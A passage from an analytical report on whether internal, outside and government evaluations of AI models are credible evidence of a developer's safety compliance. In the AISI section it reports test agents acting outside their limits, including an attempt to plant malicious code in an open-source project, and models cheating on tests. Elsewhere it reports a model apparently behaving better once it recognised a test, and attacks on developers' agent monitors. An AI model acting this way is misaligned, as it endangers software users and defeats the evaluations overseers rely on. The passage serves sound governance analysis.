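OpenAI resolved a similar doubt the other way in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI treated the model as having reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence of this. This was the first release OpenAI had put in that category.

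That cautious decision led to a dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by not following its own framework. The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

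OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed out that it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's reading may be right, and an advocacy group's accusation is not a finding. But the company wrote the rule, applied it, and explained its meaning when the explanation mattered. A prosecutor or regulator would want to know how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before any model triggered it. They could learn that from old drafts, emails and training slides, but not from another test of the model.

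Other disputes are about changes to the framework. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by replacing version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. A company can break such promises while complying fully with whichever version is in force. Still, an amendment that removes an inconvenient duty shortly before a release needs a good explanation.

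### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Self-certification has failed badly in another industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft designs are safe, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees acted on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them.

The 737 MAX had a new system called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two crashes that killed 346 people, in October 2018 and March 2019.

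A US House committee that investigated the crashes found in 2020 that Boeing had received a warning from a 2012 simulator session. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the session, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they perceived potential undue pressure.

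Boeing therefore had the right test result but did not act on it properly. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, where evaluators also work for the company whose product they assess, and often do their assessments close to a launch date. In both industries, outsiders depend on people inside the company to report bad news.

But the comparison holds only partly, because AI self-testing lacks some of the checks that Boeing's had. Boeing's employees applied federal safety standards and owed duties to a regulator that could refuse to certify the plane. Most AI developers' evaluators apply a standard that their own employer wrote, and no US agency has to approve the result. The 737 MAX also doesn't prove that self-certification always fails, since manufacturers had certified much of their own work for decades while flying became very safe.

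Boeing's criminal case was also about deception. In January 2021 the company entered a deferred prosecution agreement on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. An AI developer that ran poor tests but described them honestly would be in a different position.

Congress kept the delegation system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees may act on its behalf and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with that work.

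### What makes an internal test more credible

AI developers can protect their evaluators in similar ways without waiting for a law. The evaluation team should report to someone with no responsibility for product launches, and it should be able to delay a release until someone senior has answered its objections in writing. A separate reporting line removes one common reason for keeping quiet about a bad result, although the tests themselves may still be poorly done.

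A developer should write down its criteria before it creates a test, including how many attempts the model gets, how to count software crashes, what score triggers the threshold, and what happens if the result is inconclusive. For the staff survey, METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an answer option such as "<1% chance" or the freedom to give any percentage. Five of the sixteen participants, nearly a third, gave worried answers, and Anthropic could have decided in advance how many would count as a warning. A developer may still need to change its criteria midway, but a dated note with the reason would let an auditor judge whether the change was fair.

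Disagreement is useful evidence if the company keeps a record of it. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a review by an internal team alongside one by METR. Both teams accepted the risk assessment but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues said that they did not endorse every criticism, and reported that the process had led Anthropic to change how it trained its models. For the survey, Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that five employees had first answered differently. The employees' original answers and reasons, in their own words, would have been more informative than the company's summary.

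Someone with power over the company then has to act on what the testers found. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not. Board minutes could show whether the directors saw the private estimate or only the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", what they asked management to do about it, and whether anyone checked that management did it.

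## When an outside evaluator is independent

An outside evaluator doesn't report to anyone at the developer, but it may still need the developer's money, cooperation or permission to publish. The ECCP doesn't define independence for outside firms, so the weight of an outside report depends largely on the terms the evaluator worked under.

### The parts of independence

Those terms come down to seven questions:

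- Who chooses the evaluator? A developer with a free choice can avoid the strict ones.
- Who pays? An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be gentle.
- What may the evaluator see? Without internal records, it has to accept the developer's account of events.
- Who sets the scope? A developer can pick a narrow question to which it already knows the answer.
- Who may block or redact publication? If the developer can, the public may see only the favorable reports.
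- How can the developer dismiss the evaluator? Someone who could lose access tomorrow may hold back the harshest findings.
- What personal ties exist? People find it hard to accuse friends, former colleagues or possible future employers.

An evaluator can do well on some of these and badly on others. RAND did not need a developer's cooperation for its biological-attack study, but it learned nothing about what went on inside the company. An evaluator that wants to read internal records needs the developer's consent, and the developer can attach conditions, so evaluators with more access often have less freedom.

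Under the definition in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Outsiders can check ownership and fees fairly easily. Control over publication is harder to judge, because a developer may have that power and never use it.

### Three METR reviews of Anthropic

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, not audits, and noted that it worked under non-disclosure agreements. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, on terms that varied a lot.

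| | October 2025 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk from misaligned models | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
| What METR saw | Unredacted report, internal documents, staff interviews | The internal version of one risk report | A private risk report and extensive other internal data |
| What Anthropic kept from the public | A few technical details of its own report | Nothing in METR's review, though it could have vetoed the whole text | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, though it could not veto the conclusions |

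For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a critical draft by its internal reviewers, and sample data from its tests. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", which confirmed assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. A compliance auditor would ask similar questions. But METR could not publish the checklist answers, and it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith.

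Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR found them reasonable after considering how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's reasons were good and fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4, but it kept the estimate confidential.

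An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explained that Anthropic had improved its report in response to many of the criticisms, and that some of the remaining issues were new. This is how a review should work, but a reader of the final text can't see which problems were fixed. A prosecutor would want the earlier draft because it shows what Anthropic's staff had missed until an outsider pointed it out.

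The October 2026 review was much smaller. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

For the assessment published in November, Anthropic gave up the veto but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's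 judgment on points where another expert might have disagreed.

It is unclear which of the 2026 arrangements was more independent. The misalignment review was published in full, but only because Anthropic allowed it, and outsiders might never have known about a review that Anthropic vetoed. When a company can redact a review but not veto it, the public always learns the conclusion but may not see the reasons for it.

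Prosecutors would usually find a redacted assessment based on internal data more useful than an unredacted one based on a single document that the developer wrote. Redactions hinder prosecutors much less than they hinder the public, because prosecutors can subpoena the unredacted evidence. But they can't go back and give an evaluator better access than it had at the time.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

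### What the misalignment review concluded

A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, as The Next Web reported. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but only as a best guess. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

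They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That kind of reassurance weakens with each more capable model. It also does little to help a company get credit for its compliance program, because a model's lack of capability is not evidence that the controls work.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a light review can correct a company's public account if the reviewer sees the internal one.

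METR's earlier reviews had followed a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR thought the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized them as tests, and noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR again agreed with a conclusion about risk but not with the argument for it.

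A company could quote any of these reviews as "METR agrees that the risk is low". That would be accurate but misleading, because METR repeatedly based its conclusion partly on evidence from outside the company's argument.

### The case against METR as a check

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give "embedded evaluators", such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

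Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

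One tie between Anthropic and METR is Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky used to run the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which funded the research center from which METR later split off. He also wrote the sabotage report that METR reviewed in October 2025, together with Bowman and two others. None of this proves that METR went easy on the report, and its review listed real disagreements. But a defense lawyer who relied on that review in court would have to expect questions about these ties.

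METR's financial independence is less clear. METR refuses cash from AI companies for its services, according to Gyges, but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

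METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If that sum includes the RAND money, RAND's share is about 14%, which METR could probably survive losing. Free use of models, which METR needs for its research, is harder to replace. A developer could offer the same free use to every qualified evaluator on published terms, so that access didn't depend on staying on good terms with the company.

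Gyges's point about size is mostly right. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) puts the METR team inside Anthropic at six people. Six people can investigate one question thoroughly, but they can't supervise a company of that size. The team's size matters less if METR's job is to review Anthropic occasionally, which is also closer to what the ECCP means by periodic testing.

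Anthropic published more about the arrangement in October, a month after Gyges wrote. METR's team gets company hardware, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic has no veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬, and Anthropic confirms that METR will publish its results. These terms answer part of the objection, because Anthropic can no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

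They don't answer the objection that Anthropic can end the arrangement. Gyges would have preferred a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers of oversight. METR's work with other companies has the same weakness. METR acknowledged that any of the four developers in its pilot exercise could withdraw partway through for any reason, although it sent them the draft report a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, a developer could end an evaluator's access after a bad finding, though this would attract suspicion and prosecutors would surely ask about the timing.

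Another way for evaluators to earn trust is to publish as much evidence as possible. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was expressing personal views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as Cotra can. Readers can't do this with the November assessment of Anthropic because they lack most of the key evidence.

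Cotra also thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. On this view, METR's work is closer to scientific investigation than to bank supervision, and much of Gyges's argument is right.

Still, "not a meaningful check" is too strong. METR has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence did not support its conclusions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the text. That is some evidence that METR's reviews are a meaningful check, although METR would fail an accountant's test of independence. We can't tell from this record whether a reviewer without those friendships would have been harsher.

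### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale, AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much an audit can establish. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the company.

As of January 2026, no one in the field had gone beyond AAL-1, the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced models. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors would get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the whole organization. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

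Nobody has officially graded METR's later reviews on this scale. The misalignment review would be unlikely to rate above AAL-1, because METR accepted one company document as its only evidence. The November assessment had roughly the access that AAL-2 requires, but it covered only the speed of AI research, not Anthropic's risks as a whole. Current practice therefore seems to be at AAL-1, with a few steps toward AAL-2.

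The gap between these levels and AAL-4 matters in a criminal case because an AAL-1 audit works only if the company tells the auditor the truth. If prosecutors suspect that executives lied about their safety tests, they can't rely much on an auditor who assumed the executives were honest. The audit would be better evidence in a case about carelessness, where nobody doubts that the company gave the auditor real documents.

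Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to protect auditors' independence. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard contract terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and people moving between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and can punish US accounting firms. A judge could then consult an outside opinion on the quality of an evaluator's work.

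### Accenture, which Anthropic pays

The consulting firm Accenture works under quite different terms. In September 2026, Anthropic named the firm its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming models, testing safeguards and assessing alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators would also follow Anthropic's decisions about building and releasing models, talk directly to employees, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

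In principle, this is closer to a review of a compliance program than METR's reviews of risk reports were. Someone who can follow a release decision as it happens could see whether staff skipped a required test. Accenture also has far more people than METR. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so the value of the work depends on details the two companies are still settling.

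Anthropic pays for the work directly. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic deserves some credit for this candor, but a prosecutor could also quote the statement to show that the company knew of the weakness from the beginning.

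Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion, so Accenture as a whole could afford to lose the contract. The managers at Faculty who run the project, and who would sign a critical report, might be more worried about losing it.

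Accenture and Anthropic have other business together. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a report that frightened customers away from Claude could hurt Accenture too. By Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator shouldn't depend on Anthropic "operationally", and it is at least debatable whether Accenture meets that standard.

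Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators helps if their work overlaps, because each then knows that another might find what it left out. If Anthropic gives each one a separate subject, nobody checks their work.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped letting factories pay their auditors

Pollution control offers unusually good evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor. Since the 1990s the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

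The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and kept the rest under the old system for comparison.

The new rules changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

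- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of negotiating with the factory.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements, which the researchers call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

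Under the old system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was well above it. They reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit.

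Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' character. An AI developer therefore can't settle doubts about an evaluator just by pointing to its reputation.

Emissions also fell modestly at factories under the new rules, by about 0.21 standard deviations. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator tended to punish extreme violations, so an honest report put those factories at the greatest risk of punishment.

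The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment alone might have achieved less if factories had still chosen their auditors. The safest lesson for AI is that random assignment, central payment and back-checks together can make auditors much more honest.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and a body that none of them controlled could hire the evaluators. Anthropic says it prefers this kind of pooled funding. The fund could start with the companies that signed the White House Accord, since they have already promised to use outside evaluators.

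Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors who could measure smoke from a chimney. Few organizations can evaluate an advanced AI model, and fewer still can keep its secrets safe. Even with only three or four qualified evaluators, a lottery would stop a developer from always choosing the most lenient one. But evaluators would have to learn a new company's systems more often, which takes time, and models change every few months.

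Back-checks need a result that a second team can measure again, so they suit attacks on a safeguard better than opinions about whether a model might be misaligned. A developer could still let a second evaluator repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, without telling the first which tests would be repeated.

The drop in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on reports of high pollution. The US has no equivalent for AI models, although from 2028 Illinois developers will have to send their audit reports to the state's attorney general. If no one acts on it, a more accurate report might not change what the company does.

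These reforms would help more with Accenture than with METR. Accenture gets its fee from the company it evaluates, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. METR already refuses fees but depends on Anthropic for access. A pooled fund would not change that, but a law or a binding contract would if it prevented Anthropic from withdrawing access after a bad report.

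## Testing by government safety institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart sometimes test models before public release. Their governments fund this work, so it doesn't involve the developer's fee that makes Accenture's position awkward. A developer might therefore present a government test as the independent review that its compliance program needs.

### What the institutes can ask for

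The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute lets it demand access to models, so it depends on agreements with developers. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added one with Microsoft in May 2026.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, mainly from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Under these agreements,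 it tests models before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Neither institute has a legal right to access a model, so developers decide how much time and access testers get.

The European Union's AI Office has more power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

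### Two British cyber tests

AISI tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. The tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and longer simulated attacks on a practice network. The model improved somewhat on the challenges and a lot on the simulated attacks.

AISI let the model process up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes), and its performance was still rising at that limit. But the practice networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the model might therefore be unable to attack a well-defended system. A developer that quoted only the score would omit the caveat that matters most to a bank or a power company.

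High scores also need checking, because every model that AISI has monitored for cheating has attempted it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test environment instead of solving the task.

A second test went wrong on July 28, 2026, when AISI gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge involving GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access and with the filters against malicious hacking switched off. Agents acted outside the test's limits 19 times, across 10 of the runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the rest. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, according to Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026). Neither company sells its model in the configuration AISI used, according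 to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*.

Testing a model without its filters shows what it might do if its safeguards failed. Outsiders who use only the public product can't easily learn this.

AISI disclosed the incident a week later and changed its evaluation protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). In October, AISI published an update on its security and an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The incident shows that a government laboratory can also lose control of a test, as OpenAI did in the same month.

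### What the American institute publishes

In April 2026, the American institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers ran a set of benchmarks, combined the scores into one measure of ability, and compared the result with those of the best publicly released US models over time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the best US models had reached a similar overall level about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's model did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

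This is useful for judging international competition, but a prosecutor would learn little from it, because an average over mathematics and programming can hide a dangerous skill in one narrow field. The institute also needed no cooperation from DeepSeek, so it learned nothing about how the company controls its staff or its systems.

The American institute has since assessed two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, working with AISI on Kimi K3. In late 2024 the two institutes had published joint pre-release evaluations of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But by November 2026 the American institute had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and Congress had been asking why since August. If a developer now tells investors that the US government tested its model, the investors may have no report to check.

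### Early access under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on each model, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm.

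The other part is a voluntary framework for developers. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* sets out its terms:

- A developer may consult the government about whether a model under development is covered.
- It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It may work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

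Thirty days is close to the minimum of twenty business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for evaluators. But the American figure is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only a few hours would still be within it.

The order covers only hacking. A decision that it doesn't apply to a model therefore doesn't show whether the model could help make a biological weapon, even if the institute has looked into that under a separate agreement.

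### Why critics call it licensing

Section 3(c) of the order rules out any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for AI models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as rejecting an approval agency for AI like the one for drugs. Just Security, a legal website, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from Congress and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt.

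Events soon cast doubt on whether the testing was voluntary. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the administration forced the company to withdraw its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by imposing export controls that banned foreigners from using Fable 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI objected to this as a long-term default but called it the best way to get the model to more people. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9. On July 21, Google said that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber (Forlini, 2026).

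In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the government's treatment of OpenAI to show that it had a new policy for everyone and had not singled out Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reach the same conclusion from different political positions.

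The order does not require developers to get a license, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. But the government used a different power against Anthropic and could use it again against a company that declined to cooperate, so a sensible general counsel would probably treat early access as close to compulsory.

### What the government has not disclosed

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They discussed it with leading AI companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A month later, people familiar with the process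 told Axios that it was also unclear how a company should approach the government and who would review its model (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents on September 1. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch is choosing, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, which companies may release their products. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework. Another, a draft executive order from May, is the only record the government identified as covering the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted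 partners could have a covered model before release. The government's grounds for withholding the records include national security, confidential business information and legal advice.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking benchmark would help developers train their models to pass it. But the secrecy also makes the framework a poor compliance standard. A company can hardly follow a voluntary standard it has never seen, and even a developer that has the document may not be able to show outsiders that it complied.

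### Whether a government test counts as independent review

Government testers meet the most obvious condition, since they don't lose income if they displease the developer. They can also publish unwelcome findings, as AISI did in September 2026 with simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Governments also know things that private evaluators don't. An intelligence agency that tracks foreign hackers, for instance, may have a better idea of which abilities those hackers lack. In the US, the National Security Agency may have more of this knowledge than CAISI, whose own evaluations are unclassified.

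It is harder to show that American testers are free from political pressure. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office also collects the customer lists from which the government derives trusted partners, so an official overseeing the testers would be dealing with the companies over who gets their models. ABC News reports that some critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the center more attention and money. CAISI has no permanent head, and its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of AISI's.

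Besides testing, CAISI serves as the industry's main point of contact in the government, and NIST also assigns it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A skeptical prosecutor could raise a similar concern about CAISI, although an agency can promote an industry and still test its products honestly.

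The objection about consent applies most clearly in Britain. A developer that dislikes AISI's findings can deny it access to the next model, much as Anthropic could end METR's access. In the US the objection is weaker if the critics are right about licensing, because a developer that refused government testing might have trouble releasing its model.

The biggest difficulty is that the institutes mostly test models, and a government's test of a model reveals no more about the developer's conduct than a test by anyone else would.

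Some of AISI's work is closer to a review of the company. One of its teams attacks the internal monitors that developers use to watch their own AI agents, and published early lessons from this in July 2026. Because an outsider is testing the developer's controls, this work could address some of the questions in the ECCP if the developer records the findings and repairs.

The institutes usually don't pass or fail a model. AISI may report how far a model got in a simulated attack, but the developer decides whether the model is safe enough. Even the American threshold only determines which models qualify for early government access. A company could truthfully advertise its model as "tested by the US government", but customers might take that to mean "approved".

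By the ECCP's measure, a government tester is often more independent than an evaluator the developer hires, because it depends less on the people it checks. Its report is good evidence about the model, and sometimes about a safeguard, but the developer would still need someone else to review the compliance program.

Secrecy can limit even that evidence. Federal prosecutors could ask another agency for classified test results, but a developer that wanted to use them at trial would have to notify the court in advance under the Classified Information Procedures Act. The judge could then let the government substitute a summary for the original.

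### If the government did not object

Suppose a developer gives the government a new model for 30 days, no official objects, and the developer releases it. One of the developer's employees then uses the model to break into a competitor's network, and federal prosecutors charge the developer. Could the developer argue in its defense that the government had the model for a month and did not object to the release?

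US law has a narrow defense for people who break the law because an official misled them about it. Lawyers call it entrapment by estoppel. Courts word the test differently, but a defendant generally has to show that:

- an official with authority over the matter told it that the conduct was legal;
- it actually relied on that statement; and
- its reliance was reasonable, given who the official was and what they said.

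A company can use this defense. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors had charged a manufacturer with discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the law, had long read it as covering only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court held that the company was entitled to present evidence that the Corps's regulations had misled it.

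The AI developer would fail at the first step because nobody told it anything. If the testers are silent after 30 days, they might have found no problem, run out of time, or looked only at hacking. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), by contrast, police officials had in effect told demonstrators that they could gather across the street from a courthouse, and the Supreme Court overturned the demonstrators' leader's conviction for demonstrating near it.

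A favorable test report would not help much more, because the defense protects reliance on statements about the law, not on factual findings such as "This model cannot complete our simulated attack." CAISI also has no authority to interpret the hacking statute. The Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and no law requires it to adopt the view of a testing center in another department. A state prosecution like the one Florida is considering would be even harder to block with this defense, because courts usually require the misleading official to belong to the prosecuting government.

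The defense is more plausible if an official gives specific permission in writing. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so a letter from its export office saying that a developer may lawfully offer a model to certain foreign customers could protect the developer if prosecutors later charged it with an illegal export. The government's messages about trusted partners might also protect a developer charged with giving one of those partners access. Neither the letter nor the messages would excuse a crime that the developer's staff later committed with the model.

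A government test could also support a developer's claim of good faith. If prosecutors charged the developer with lying about its model's safety, it could point out that government testers had reached the same conclusion. That would be persuasive only if the developer had given the testers its bad results along with the good ones. Knowingly giving federal testers materially false information can itself be a crime.

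## Whether another tester could reach the same result

A developer that cites a test, whether its own staff or a government institute ran it, is asking a prosecutor to believe one team's number. The prosecutor has more reason to believe it if other people could check it, which they could do in several ways:

- To repeat a test, someone runs it again on the same setup, with the same model version, tasks, prompts, tools and scoring. If the score holds, it wasn't a fluke.
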